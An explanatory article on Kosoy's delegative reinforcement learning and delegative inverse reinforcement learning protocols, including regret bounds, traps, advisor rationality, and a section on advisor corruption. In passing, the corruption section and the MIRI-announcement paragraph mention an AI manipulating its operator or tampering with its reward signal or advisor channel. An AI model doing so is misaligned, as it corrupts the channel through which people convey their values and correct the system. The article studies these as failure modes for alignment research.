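# Delegation to a human advisor in the learning-theoretic alignment programme: from value learning to precursor detection

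## What are these protocols for, and what does delegation do in them?

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people they serve want. Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2018 and still leads it. Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, introduces her as an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, and the Long-Term Future Fund.

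The programme aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which are systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that researchers could use such a theory to model an AI system and prove, within the model, that a given design is aligned. The remaining doubt would be about the model's assumptions, which people could check one at a time. She compares this with computer security, where a provably secure protocol still fails if someone picks their birthday as a password. She considers experiments alone insufficient because, without a theory, it is hard to know whether their results will carry over to a larger system or a different architecture.

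Part of the programme consists of protocols, which are rules for how an AI and a person interact, who acts when, and what each observes. The user is the person whose values the AI is meant to serve. Several of the protocols grew out of delegation, in which the AI may at any step let a human advisor choose the action and then observe the choice. In the delegative protocols, the advisor and the user are the same person. Kosoy introduced delegation to deal with the problem in learning theory that some mistakes are permanent.

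### Agents, regret and learnability

The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent interacts with an environment in rounds. In each round the agent takes an action, the environment changes state, and the agent observes something and receives a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far.

To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole history. Kosoy uses a weighted sum in which later rewards count for less:

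$$U=(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}r_n$$

Here $r_n$ is the reward in round $n$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The agent in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead, so $\gamma=0.999$ gives a horizon of roughly a thousand rounds, and the horizon grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. A hypothesis is one candidate description of the environment, and the prior is the agent's starting probabilities over hypotheses. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected score averaged over the prior.

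Regret is the expected score the agent would get if it knew the true environment from the start and followed the best policy for it, minus the expected score of the policy it does follow. A set of environments is learnable if one policy brings the regret towards zero in every one of them as the horizon grows. The policy can depend on the length of the horizon but not on which environment is the true one, since the agent has to find that out.

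Regret is a stricter test than average performance over a prior, and Kosoy wants the stricter test because people live in one particular world, not an average of worlds. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that if a countable set of environments is learnable at all, a Bayes-optimal agent learns it, provided its prior gives every environment in the set some weight. An ordinary Bayesian agent is therefore good enough for learnable sets, and the remaining problem is sets that are not learnable.

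### Why permanent mistakes defeat learning

Two environments are enough to produce such a set. In world 1, action A leads to a good state that lasts forever and gives a reward of 1 per round, and action B leads to a bad state that lasts forever and gives 0. In world 2, the effects of A and B are swapped. The agent must choose before it can observe anything that distinguishes the two worlds.

If the agent's policy picks A with probability $q$, its regret is $1-q$ in world 1 and $q$ in world 2. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least 1/2 in at least one of the worlds. A longer horizon does not help, because the agent's first informative observation is the outcome of its choice. If the states were reversible, the agent could try both actions, lose a round or so out of a thousand, and choose correctly from then on.

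The bad state is a trap, meaning a state from which the lost value can never be recovered. A loss that no policy could have avoided does not count as a trap, because regret compares the agent with the best policy available. The same problem affects AIXI, the idealised agent of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which Kosoy takes as the starting point of her programme. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and maximises expected reward. Its hypotheses include pairs like worlds 1 and 2, so no regret bound can hold for AIXI across all of them.

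An agent without outside help can go wrong here in two opposite ways, which Kosoy likens to Scylla and Charybdis in a 2017 post. One is "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 in every round, and an untried one either gives 1 in every round or, on its first use, traps the agent at 0 permanently. If the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the trap, trying the new action has an expected reward of 0.4 per round, so a Bayes-optimal agent sticks with the familiar one. It therefore never gets evidence that could change its prior, and if the new action was in fact harmless, it forgoes half of the attainable reward forever.

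The other way is to explore. Many learning algorithms with performance guarantees try actions at random some of the time, which works well when errors are recoverable. But if an action leads to a trap, an agent that takes it in 1% of rounds has less than a 1% chance of avoiding the trap for 500 rounds. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms achieving low regret over broad classes of environments this way eventually enter every trap they encounter.

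Learning theorists have mostly avoided the problem. Some assume that the environment contains no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the environment after each one or measure regret in a way that takes earlier disasters as given. Under that measure, an agent can do irreversible damage in the first episode and still have low regret, because its later episodes are compared with the best that any agent could do after the damage. Neither approach suits Kosoy's examples of a spacecraft or an operating theatre if no simulation is accurate enough to train in.

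### What delegation changes

In the two-world example, the agent lacks a piece of knowledge that a person may well have. People know a great deal about which actions are disastrous. Much of that knowledge is partly intuitive and hard to write down as a formal prior, but a person can still show it by acting.

Suppose the agent can also delegate, letting an advisor act in its place while it watches, and that it assumes the advisor never enters a trap. Each hypothesis now describes both the world and how the advisor behaves in it. In world 1 the advisor takes A, and in world 2 the advisor takes B. The agent delegates, sees A, and rules out world 2, because the advisor would never take A there. By delegating, the agent has avoided the trap and learned which world it is in. In Kosoy's 2019 version of the example, the safe action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent facing the same choice in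 the next round, so the agent needs to delegate only once and can then act on its own.

The impossibility result still holds. The agent needs information from the advisor to tell the two worlds apart, and it must start with correct assumptions about how the advisor behaves.

Delegating also lowers the agent's score, because advisors are imperfect. Kosoy gave an example in the discussion under her 2017 post. There are three actions: 0 is a trap, 1 pays nothing this round, and 2 pays 1 this round. The advisor almost never takes 0 but chooses 2 only slightly more often than 1, so an agent that always delegated could count on a score only a little above 1/2. Kosoy's agent, which doesn't know at first which action is which, instead delegates for a while, notes which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action in every later round, so its score approaches 1. If the horizon is $t$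 rounds, the number of delegations grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 delegations in a million rounds, or 1%.

So the agent has to decide when to ask. If it asks too rarely, it risks the trap. If it asks too often, it performs about as poorly as its mediocre advisor and uses up a person's time.

### The 2019 theorem

Kosoy's 2019 paper makes this precise for delegative reinforcement learning (DRL). The environment is a finite Markov decision process, meaning that it has finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. The advisor must be what Kosoy calls $\epsilon$-sane, meaning that in every state it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.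 Kosoy also assumes that a delegated action affects the world exactly as it would if the agent had taken it, and that the agent sees its reward in every round. Under these assumptions, she proves that some policy has small regret whichever hypothesis is true, without resets and without assuming that the environment has no traps.

The proof rests on an explicit algorithm, whose rule for when to ask is simple:

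1. At the start of each interval of $T$ rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts a policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still in play. If under each of them the advisor would sometimes take this action in this state, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never takes a fatal one, and the agent goes ahead.
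3. If under even one of them the advisor would never take the action, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its probabilities on what it sees, and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The agent learns about traps in the third step. It delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, which is when watching the advisor is informative. The fourth step stops a far-fetched hypothesis from forcing delegation forever. It also brings a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis, so the regret bound contains a term proportional to $\eta N$.

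With $\eta$ and $T$ tuned to the horizon, and for a long enough horizon, the regret is at most

$$C\left(N^{6}\ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{t}$ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. With high probability the number of delegations grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold, so the agent asks in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

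This is a strong result about a toy model, and it requires little of the advisor. In a problem without traps, even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane for small enough $\epsilon$. Always delegating to such an advisor gives a regret that never shrinks, so the theorem does not just amount to handing the job to a competent person. The bound's dependence on the number of hypotheses, $N$, is much less encouraging. It grows faster than $N^{3/2}$, so doubling $N$ nearly triples the bound, and a realistic agent would consider an astronomical number of hypotheses. The algorithm also has to know its horizon in advance. Kosoy states these restrictions herself, and MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2019), describes the models as making "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" while capturing some essential features of the problem.

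The announcement also mentions results omitted from the paper. Under certain assumptions, a DRL agent never allows tampering with its reward signal or its communication channel with the advisor, because states in which this has happened count as traps. The same argument applies to harmful changes to the agent's own code. In another variant, the agent can prevent a catastrophe that the advisor could not have prevented alone.

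### When the reward is unknown

The assumption that matters most for alignment is that every hypothesis in the 2019 theorem has the same reward function, which lets the agent read its reward off the current state. The hypotheses differ only about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. This may be acceptable for a machine with a fixed task, but nobody has such a function for what a person values, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that people care about things they never observe, such as how many others suffer from malaria. If the reward is unknown, the agent has to learn what the user wants as well as how the world works, and it has to avoid permanent mistakes while it is still unsure of both. Kosoy's value-learning protocols address how it could do that, and with what guarantee.

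Kosoy had tackled the harder version first. In delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), the 2017 protocol, the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function and learns about both from delegated actions. She proved that such an agent attains nearly all the available value as the horizon grows, under a strong assumption about how rational the advisor is. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (October 2017) relaxed that assumption and, in exchange, let the agent observe the reward. The 2019 paper belongs to this second line. When the agent observes the reward, the advisor's choices only have to show what is safe, whereas in DIRL they also have to show what is good, which is much more demanding for the advisor.

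The later protocols, which all appeared after Kosoy's first full statement of the programme in July 2018, use other sources of information about the user's values or are meant to provide other guarantees. In dialogic reinforcement learning (DLRL), the agent learns values by asking the user questions. The Hippocratic principle requires that, by the user's own beliefs, running the AI be no worse in expectation than leaving the user to act alone. In PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, the AI looks for the agents that came before it, selects the user among them, and helps that user. By 2023 Kosoy had renamed PreDCA physicalist superimitation, where "superimitation" means that the AI pursues another agent's goals better than that agent can. The current name is computational superimitation. Work on the programme continues, and Kosoy's *Shortform*, a running page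 of research notes, links to a call for mentees from January 2026.

DIRL and DRL come with proofs, whereas *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes superimitation as a "hypothesized" protocol. The proposals also rest on different mathematics. The delegation theorems are ordinary Bayesian results. They assume that the prior is a single probability distribution, that each hypothesis specifies its environment completely, and that one of the hypotheses is true. The last assumption is hard to meet in practice because the real world is more complicated than anything an agent can simulate. Infra-Bayesianism, which replaces single distributions with sets of them and plans for the worst case within the set, entered the programme later, partly to avoid this assumption. Readers often take infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda, as Kosoy complained in 2023, but the delegation theorems don't use it.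 PreDCA and its successors do, through a framework called infra-Bayesian physicalism.

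## How can an agent learn a person's values by delegating actions to them?

In delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), the agent never observes a reward, so it learns about the user's values only by watching the advisor, who knows both the environment and the reward function. The guarantee Kosoy proves in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the advisor's rationality meets a quantitative threshold given in the theorem.

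### From watching a person to playing a game with one

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from someone's observed behaviour and infers the reward function they seem to be maximising. This only works if the person's behaviour is close to optimal, and even then many reward functions usually fit, including one that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour.

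*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the problem as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot gains from learning it and the human gains from teaching it. Finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot observe everything, and the robot needs to know only the current state and its own beliefs about the reward.

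Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies example shows why teaching differs from doing the task well. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$. If only the human's items counted, the best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02, where one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers a strong liking for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. So by giving up 0.02 now, the human gains about 4 later. In their simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, a robot using standard IRL also did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones.

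Kosoy describes DIRL as a special case of this cooperative game, which is true only loosely. In the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, the robot knows the rules by which the world changes and lacks only the reward function. The DIRL agent is uncertain about the world as well. Its environments are also more general, since what happens next may depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

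Delegation gives the agent control over who acts. In the cooperative game, both players normally move in every round, so the robot has to do something even when it doesn't know what is safe. In DIRL, only one action takes effect per round, and the agent either chooses it or passes the choice to the advisor. It can put off any action it is unsure about until it has seen what the advisor does in the same situation. Kosoy credits this "ask for help" setting to Clouse, who studied it in 1997, but Kosoy found few theoretical results about it.

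The timing of demonstrations matters because of traps, which are mistakes with permanent consequences. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) studies an agent that acts for a person across a sequence of tasks and receives a demonstration each time it surprises the person by acting suboptimally. That is a sensible way to learn if a bad action affects only one task. If the harm can be permanent, the agent needs the demonstration before it acts.

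The two frameworks also aim at different kinds of result. The best joint policy in the cooperative game requires the players to coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. Kosoy instead asks what the agent can guarantee with any advisor whose behaviour meets a fixed condition.

### How rational the advisor has to be

The condition uses two quantities. $V(h)$ is the best score attainable after the history $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ is the best score attainable after $h$ if the next action is $a$. The difference $V(h)-Q(h,a)$ is the loss of action $a$, which is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other.

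An advisor is $\beta$-rational if, for every history and every action,

$$\alpha(a\mid h)\;\le\; e^{-\beta\,(V(h)-Q(h,a))}\;\max_{b}\,\alpha(b\mid h)$$

where $\alpha(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the advisor takes $a$. In words, the more an action loses, the less likely the advisor is to take it compared with their favourite action, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the likelihood falls. The favourite must itself have zero loss, so the advisor's most likely action is always an optimal one. A "soft maximiser", who chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, meets the condition exactly. IRL researchers commonly model people this way.

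Scores run from 0 to 1 over the whole future, which makes $\beta$ hard to read off directly. Kosoy writes the discount factor as $e^{-1/t}$, so that $t$ is roughly the planning horizon in rounds. One round's reward is then worth about $1/t$. Take $t=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\beta=10{,}000$:

| What the action throws away | Loss | Likelihood relative to the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| One round's reward | 0.000001 | 0.99 |
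| A hundred rounds' reward | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| The entire future (a trap) | 1 | about $10^{-4343}$ |

This advisor barely distinguishes between the best action and one that wastes a round, but almost never enters a trap. With $\beta=1{,}000{,}000$, the advisor would take an action that wastes one round 0.37 times as often as the best one. Someone who applies a fixed softmax to the next reward would reach this level, which Kosoy notes is higher than her theorem requires.

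The condition excludes an advisor who teaches by deliberately picking a slightly worse option, as the human does in the office-supplies game. The DIRL advisor just does the task well, and the guarantee does not depend on the advisor working out what the agent currently believes. Each delegated action is therefore probably less informative than it could be, but the agent can keep delegating, whereas the robot in the office-supplies game gets a single demonstration.

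In exchange, DIRL assumes that the advisor is nearly optimal, as IRL does in general. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this assumption "a big limitation" when the person is still learning how to act well.

### The theorem

Kosoy uses "universe" to mean an environment together with a reward function. Each of the agent's hypotheses consists of a universe and a policy for the advisor in that universe. The agent can learn about a reward it never sees because the advisor behaves differently in two universes that have the same physics but whose rewards call for different actions.

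According to the theorem, any countable set of universes is learnable if the advisor is $\beta$-rational in each of them, where $\beta$ may depend on the horizon $t$ but must grow faster than $t^{2/3}$. This holds even though the agent sees no rewards and some universes may contain traps. A Bayes-optimal agent learns the set if its prior gives every universe some weight. The full theorem also allows for situations in which the advisor becomes corrupted, as long as the agent can avoid them.

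A commenter on the post doubted this, because a person who is a soft maximiser takes every action with positive probability, including the one that leads to a trap. An agent that delegates to such a person to avoid traps will sometimes end up in one, and a fixed chance of permanent loss keeps regret from going to zero.

Kosoy replies that the chance is not fixed, because both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on the horizon. As the horizon grows, falling into a trap means losing more rounds, and an advisor with a larger $\beta$ takes more care to avoid it. In the table above, the chance is $10^{-4343}$ for each of ten thousand delegations, so the total is negligible. The reply is correct, but it means that the theorem is about a sequence of increasingly careful advisors. It gives no guarantee for a person whose carefulness stays the same while the stakes rise.

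### What the agent does in each round

To prove the theorem Kosoy constructs an explicit policy for the case of finitely many universes, say $N$ of them. The agent starts by giving each one probability $1/N$. In every round it then does the following:

1. For each available action, it computes the expected loss, averaging the action's loss in each universe over its current probabilities.
2. If the smallest expected loss is below a threshold $\epsilon=\beta^{-1}t^{-1/3}$, it takes that action itself.
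3. Otherwise it delegates, and sees both what the advisor did and what happened next.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. After a delegation, a universe gains weight if its version of the advisor was likely to make that choice.
5. It drops any universe whose probability has fallen to $t^{-1/3}$ or below, and rescales the rest.

For example, suppose that the agent can make tea or coffee each round. In one universe the user gets a reward of 1 for each cup of tea and nothing for coffee, and in the other the rewards are reversed. If the horizon is a million rounds and $\beta$ is also a million, the threshold is $10^{-8}$.

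At the start, the agent considers the two universes equally likely. Whichever drink it makes, it has an even chance of losing a reward worth $10^{-6}$, so the expected loss is $5\times10^{-7}$. This is fifty times the threshold, so the agent delegates. If the user likes tea, the advisor makes tea about 73% of the time and coffee 27%. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds in favour of the tea universe by $e$, about 2.7, and each cup of coffee divides them by the same factor. Once the advisor has made five more cups of tea than of coffee, the probability of the coffee universe is 0.7%, below the 1% cut-off, so the agent drops that universe and makes tea from then on. On average this takes about eleven delegations out of a million rounds.

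There is a 0.7% chance that the cups wrongly indicate coffee. The agent then settles on coffee for good, and because it observes no rewards, it never discovers the mistake. Nearly all the regret in this example comes from that possibility.

The agent needs only an action with a small expected loss, so it doesn't have to work out the reward function. This removes much of the ambiguity in IRL. If two reward functions have the same optimal action in every situation, the agent never has to tell them apart. A universe in which every reward is zero would fit anything the advisor does, but no action has any loss there, so that possibility doesn't affect which action the agent prefers.

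The policy for finitely many universes extends easily to a countable list. At each horizon the agent considers only the first $k$ universes on the list. $k$ grows with the horizon, so every universe is eventually considered, but slowly enough that the agent's regret on those $k$ keeps shrinking. The finite policy already requires $t>N^3$, because otherwise the agent would drop every universe at the start. At a horizon of a million rounds, it can therefore consider fewer than a hundred universes.

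### Why the agent runs out of reasons to ask

The proof requires a limit on the number of delegations. Kosoy derives one by arguing that the agent has a finite amount of uncertainty about which universe is true, and that every delegation removes some of it.

The agent delegates only if no action has a small expected loss across the universes it still considers plausible. But in each universe the advisor's favourite action has no loss, so the favourite cannot be the same action in all of them. The advisor's behaviour must therefore differ between universes, and the agent learns something about which universe it is in by watching the advisor.

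The proof turns this into numbers. In each universe, divide the probability of every action by the probability of the advisor's favourite, so that the favourite scores 1. If the advisor behaved identically in all universes, some action would score 1 in every one of them, and its average score would be 1. Whenever the agent delegates, though, $\beta$-rationality forces the average score of every action down to $1-0.63\,t^{-1/3}$ or less. The advisor's policies must differ by at least enough to produce that gap. A standard inequality in information theory, Pinsker's, converts the gap into a minimum amount of information per delegation:

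$$I\;\ge\;\frac{(1-e^{-1})^2}{8|\mathcal{A}|^2}\;t^{-2/3}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The agent's initial uncertainty over $N$ equally likely universes is $\ln N$ in the same units. Dividing one by the other shows that the expected number of delegations is at most a constant times $|\mathcal{A}|^2\ln N\;t^{2/3}$.

This argument only works if the agent drops unlikely universes, as the 2019 algorithm also does. An agent that kept them might give a probability of one in a million to a universe in which making tea is a trap. In the example above, that universe alone gives tea an expected loss of $10^{-6}$, a hundred times the threshold, so the agent would delegate. Seeing the advisor make tea would tell it almost nothing, because it already thinks the universe very unlikely. With enough such universes, it could delegate over and over while learning very little, and the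 limit would fail.

The agent again runs a small risk of dropping the true universe. It drops a universe only when that universe's probability is at most $t^{-1/3}$, and it can drop at most $N-1$ universes, so the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most $(N-1)\,t^{-1/3}$. With two universes and a million rounds, this bound is 1%, which is consistent with the 0.7% in the tea example.

### Where the two-thirds comes from

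Total regret is the sum of the losses in each round, with later rounds discounted. Some losses come from rounds in which the agent acts, and the rest from rounds in which the advisor acts. In a comment under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reader derives the exponent by balancing these two kinds of loss.

Suppose that the threshold for acting alone were $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$, with $x$ still to be chosen. The agent acts in most of the roughly $t$ rounds that matter, and each time it loses at most the threshold. Ignoring constants, this adds up to

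$$t\cdot\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}=\frac{t^{\,1-1/x}}{\beta}$$

A delegated round costs about $1/\beta$ on average. Actions with losses much larger than $1/\beta$ are so improbable under a $\beta$-rational advisor that they contribute little, and the others don't cost much. By the information argument, the threshold $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$ leads to about $t^{2/x}$ delegations, so together they cost

$$\frac{t^{\,2/x}}{\beta}$$

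A stricter threshold lowers the first cost and raises the second. With a horizon of a million rounds and $\beta$ also a million, the figures are:

| $x$ | Delegations | Loss from acting alone | Loss from delegating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | about 1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |

The two regret terms grow at the same rate when $1-1/x=2/x$, which gives $x=3$. Each is then $t^{2/3}/\beta$. For the regret to vanish, $\beta$ must grow faster than $t^{2/3}$, which is the condition in the theorem.

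At a horizon of a million rounds, $t^{2/3}$ is 10,000. If the advisor's $\beta$ equals the horizon, the bound on the loss is around $10{,}000/1{,}000{,}000=0.01$. If $\beta$ is the square root of the horizon, 1,000, the bound is $10{,}000/1{,}000=10$. This guarantees nothing, since no agent can lose more than 1, and the bound gets worse as the horizon grows. If $\beta$ grows only slightly faster than $t^{2/3}$, the bound shrinks slowly. With $\beta=t^{0.7}$, it is 0.63 at a million rounds and doesn't fall to 0.1 until the horizon reaches $10^{30}$.

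Kosoy restated the result in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* as a regret of order $n^{2/3}$ over $n$ rounds. The two-thirds here describes the total reward lost, counted in rounds, and is easy to confuse with the condition on $\beta$. It corresponds to an advisor whose $\beta$ grows in proportion to the horizon. Over $t$ rounds, a loss of $t^{-1/3}$ on the scale from 0 to 1 amounts to $t^{2/3}$ rounds' worth of reward. For the merely sane advisor of that later post, who need not favour the best action, the regret is somewhat worse, of order $n^{3/4}$.

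The constants so far left out are large. Kosoy's follow-up post, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, proves the same theorem from a more general definition of a rational advisor and writes out the bound. Apart from a term for corruption that vanishes as the horizon grows, the regret averaged over the $N$ universes is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{t}+\frac{8|\mathcal{A}|^3\ln N}{e(1-e^{-1})^2}\right)\frac{t^{2/3}}{\beta}+\frac{N-1}{t^{1/3}}$$

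For the tea and coffee example the bound is 0.43, although the agent's actual regret is about 0.007. With ten actions, a thousand universes and $\beta=t$, the bound falls to 0.1 only when the horizon reaches about $10^{17}$ rounds, or over four billion years at one action per second. The theorem is best read as a statement about what happens in the limit. The proof is loose, so an actual agent might do far better, but the proof doesn't show that it would at a practical horizon.

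The exponent may also be loose, because Kosoy proves that growth faster than $t^{2/3}$ is enough but does not prove that slower growth must fail. In the tea and coffee example, setting $\beta$ to the borderline value of 10,000 raises the threshold to $10^{-6}$, which is above the expected loss of guessing, $5\times10^{-7}$. The agent therefore picks a drink at once and never asks the advisor. It loses half a cup per round on average, which over a million rounds adds up to half of all the value.

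But the advisor's choices still show which drink is right. The advisor makes the right drink about 50.25% of the time, so some 90,000 delegations would identify it with 99% confidence, losing around 5% of the value in total. A Bayes-optimal agent would do at least that well on average over the two universes. So the problem in this example is the threshold rule, which treats each small loss separately. A $\beta$ that grows faster than the square root of $t$ would be enough. The proof doesn't settle whether anything similar holds for environments in general.

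The theorem as stated does not penalise the agent for using the advisor's time. Kosoy remarks that adding a penalty for each delegation would not change the proof much. If each penalty equalled a full round's reward, the 10,000 delegations at a horizon of a million would take away a further 1% of the value. The number of requests is therefore a fairly minor problem in the limit. It is harder to find an advisor who knows the true environment and whose most likely action is the best one in every situation the agent may ask about.

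## What does the value-learning guarantee require of the advisor?

The DIRL theorem assumes that the advisor knows the true environment. Kosoy calls this unrealistic in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* itself, because any human operator is unsure about many things. But simply dropping the assumption doesn't work, because if the advisor knows no more than the agent, delegating doesn't help in the two-world example, and no policy can guarantee a good result.

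### An advisor who has only beliefs

Kosoy's first corollary assumes the advisor has a belief $\xi$ about the environment instead of knowing it. The belief assigns a probability to each possible environment, and the advisor acts $\beta$-rationally according to it. After any history, their most likely action is one that a perfect planner would choose after updating $\xi$ on that history.

The agent's prior also has to meet a condition. Supposing that the advisor's belief is $\xi$, the agent must give each environment $k$ the same probability as the advisor does, $\xi(k)$. In effect, the agent assumes that the advisor is calibrated, so that events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A Bayes-optimal agent then satisfies

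$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\xi}\big[U_k(\pi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\xi}\big[U_k(\text{agent})\big]\;\to\;0$$

as the horizon grows, where $U_k(\pi)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ in environment $k$ under the advisor's reward function. Judged by the advisor's beliefs, the agent ends up doing as well as any policy could. The proof is short. Averaging the environments according to $\xi$ gives another environment, which the advisor does know, so the original theorem applies to it.

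In the two-world example, suppose the advisor is 90% sure that action A leads to the good state and B to the bad one. The agent delegates and the advisor takes A. Under the advisor's beliefs, the expected score is 0.9, which no policy can beat. The corollary still holds if the advisor is wrong and the agent loses everything.

A second corollary gives a stronger guarantee when mistakes are recoverable. If the environments that the advisor considers possible form a learnable set, the agent's regret goes to zero in each of them, including those the advisor thought unlikely. A mistaken belief then delays the agent but does not change the outcome.

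Kosoy argues that a designer can't reasonably ask for more than the first corollary guarantees. Designers can judge whether to run an AI only by their own beliefs, so the most they can want is an AI that acts optimally according to those beliefs. Nobody can write all of those beliefs down as a prior, but delegation is a way to transmit them to the AI.

This is a good argument about the decision to switch the AI on. It is less reassuring about what happens afterwards, because the calibration condition is a feature of the agent's prior and holds whether or not the advisor deserves the trust, so an overconfident advisor gets an equally overconfident agent. The condition also describes an agent that starts out knowing no more about the world than its advisor, which would be odd for a system that had read every chemistry textbook. The advisor must also reason almost perfectly from their beliefs,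 and Kosoy says she is ignoring limits on computation here.

The corollaries apply only to DIRL. The later protocol requires only that the advisor be sane. Kosoy has said that a belief-based version of it would be difficult as long as the theory requires finite Markov decision processes, because the model would have to include the advisor's beliefs.

### An advisor who may slip

Tom Everitt, a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, asked in a comment how a soft maximiser could keep an agent out of traps. Kosoy answered that the advisor grows more careful as the horizon lengthens. Everitt at first objected that if there is always some chance that an action is infinitely bad, the agent will always do better to ask, however small the chance and however large the penalty for asking. Kosoy replied that nothing in the framework is infinitely bad. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a trap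 can lower the score by at most 1, and the agent can risk one as long as the probability shrinks to zero.

Everitt also thought the agent's regret must be linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. That is correct for a fixed policy. A policy with a 1% chance of falling into a trap loses, on average, at least 10,000 rounds' worth of reward out of a million, and 10 million out of a billion. Kosoy's theorem lets the agent's and advisor's policies change with the horizon, so Everitt and Kosoy were using different definitions of regret.

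The difference matters when applying the result to a person. Suppose an advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal slip each time they act, whatever the stakes, and the agent delegates about $t^{2/3}$ times over $t$ rounds. Over a million rounds, that means 10,000 delegations and a 1% risk of a fatal slip. Over a billion rounds, it means a million delegations and a 63% risk. Infrequent delegation gives real protection at moderate horizons, but if the advisor's error rate is fixed, that protection eventually disappears.

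### An advisor who may become corrupt

The advisor's choices are useful only while they reflect the user's values. Kosoy lists several ways this could stop: someone or something might sabotage the channel from the operator to the AI (she calls this wireheading), the AI might manipulate the operator, or a different entity might take the operator's place. She models such corruption as permanent, since every continuation of a corrupt history is also corrupt.

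The theorem allows for corruption under two conditions. First, corruption must be avoidable, meaning that some policy earns nearly all the value and, with probability approaching 1, avoids corruption for a time $D(t)$ that grows faster than the horizon $t$. Second, the advisor must act as if the agent would minimise the user's score from the moment corruption occurred.

Kosoy uses the condition on the advisor to build an altered universe in which corruption has the worst possible consequences. An uncorrupted advisor is $\beta$-rational in that universe, so the original theorem shows that the agent does well there. The true universe is never worse than the altered one, and because corruption is avoidable, the best attainable value is nearly the same in both. An agent that does well in the altered universe therefore does well in the true one.

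Kosoy calls this degree of aversion "much too strong". By the time the advisor becomes corrupt, the agent may have learned enough to notice and carry on without them, and even an agent that knew only its prior would usually do better than the worst possible policy. People are not this averse to corruption either. Someone who lets an assistant choose their news accepts some risk of being swayed, and does not treat it like the risk of losing everything.

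A commenter criticised the definition of avoidability instead. For the event "a brick hits you in the face before round 3", a policy could dodge in round 1 and stand still in round 2, when the brick arrives. The pain passes, so the policy still earns nearly all the value over a long horizon. If $D(t)$ is the constant 1, the policy has avoided the brick for $D(t)$ rounds, so the event counts as avoidable even though it is certain to happen under this policy. The commenter concluded that the definition is only meaningful for failures that are lasting and severe enough to keep the agent away from the optimum.

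The counterexample depends on taking $D(t)$ to grow more slowly than $t$. The definition in the post requires it to grow faster, so at a horizon of a million rounds the policy would have to avoid the brick for more than a million rounds. Standing still in round 2 fails that test. The event still counts as avoidable if the agent could also have dodged in round 2, which is what "avoidable" ordinarily means.

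The commenter is right about a related point, though. The theorem guarantees only total value, and one painful round accounts for about one part in $t$ of that total, so an agent that walked into an avoidable brick would still satisfy the theorem. For the same reason, the theorem rules out corruption only where a hostile agent could do lasting damage afterwards.

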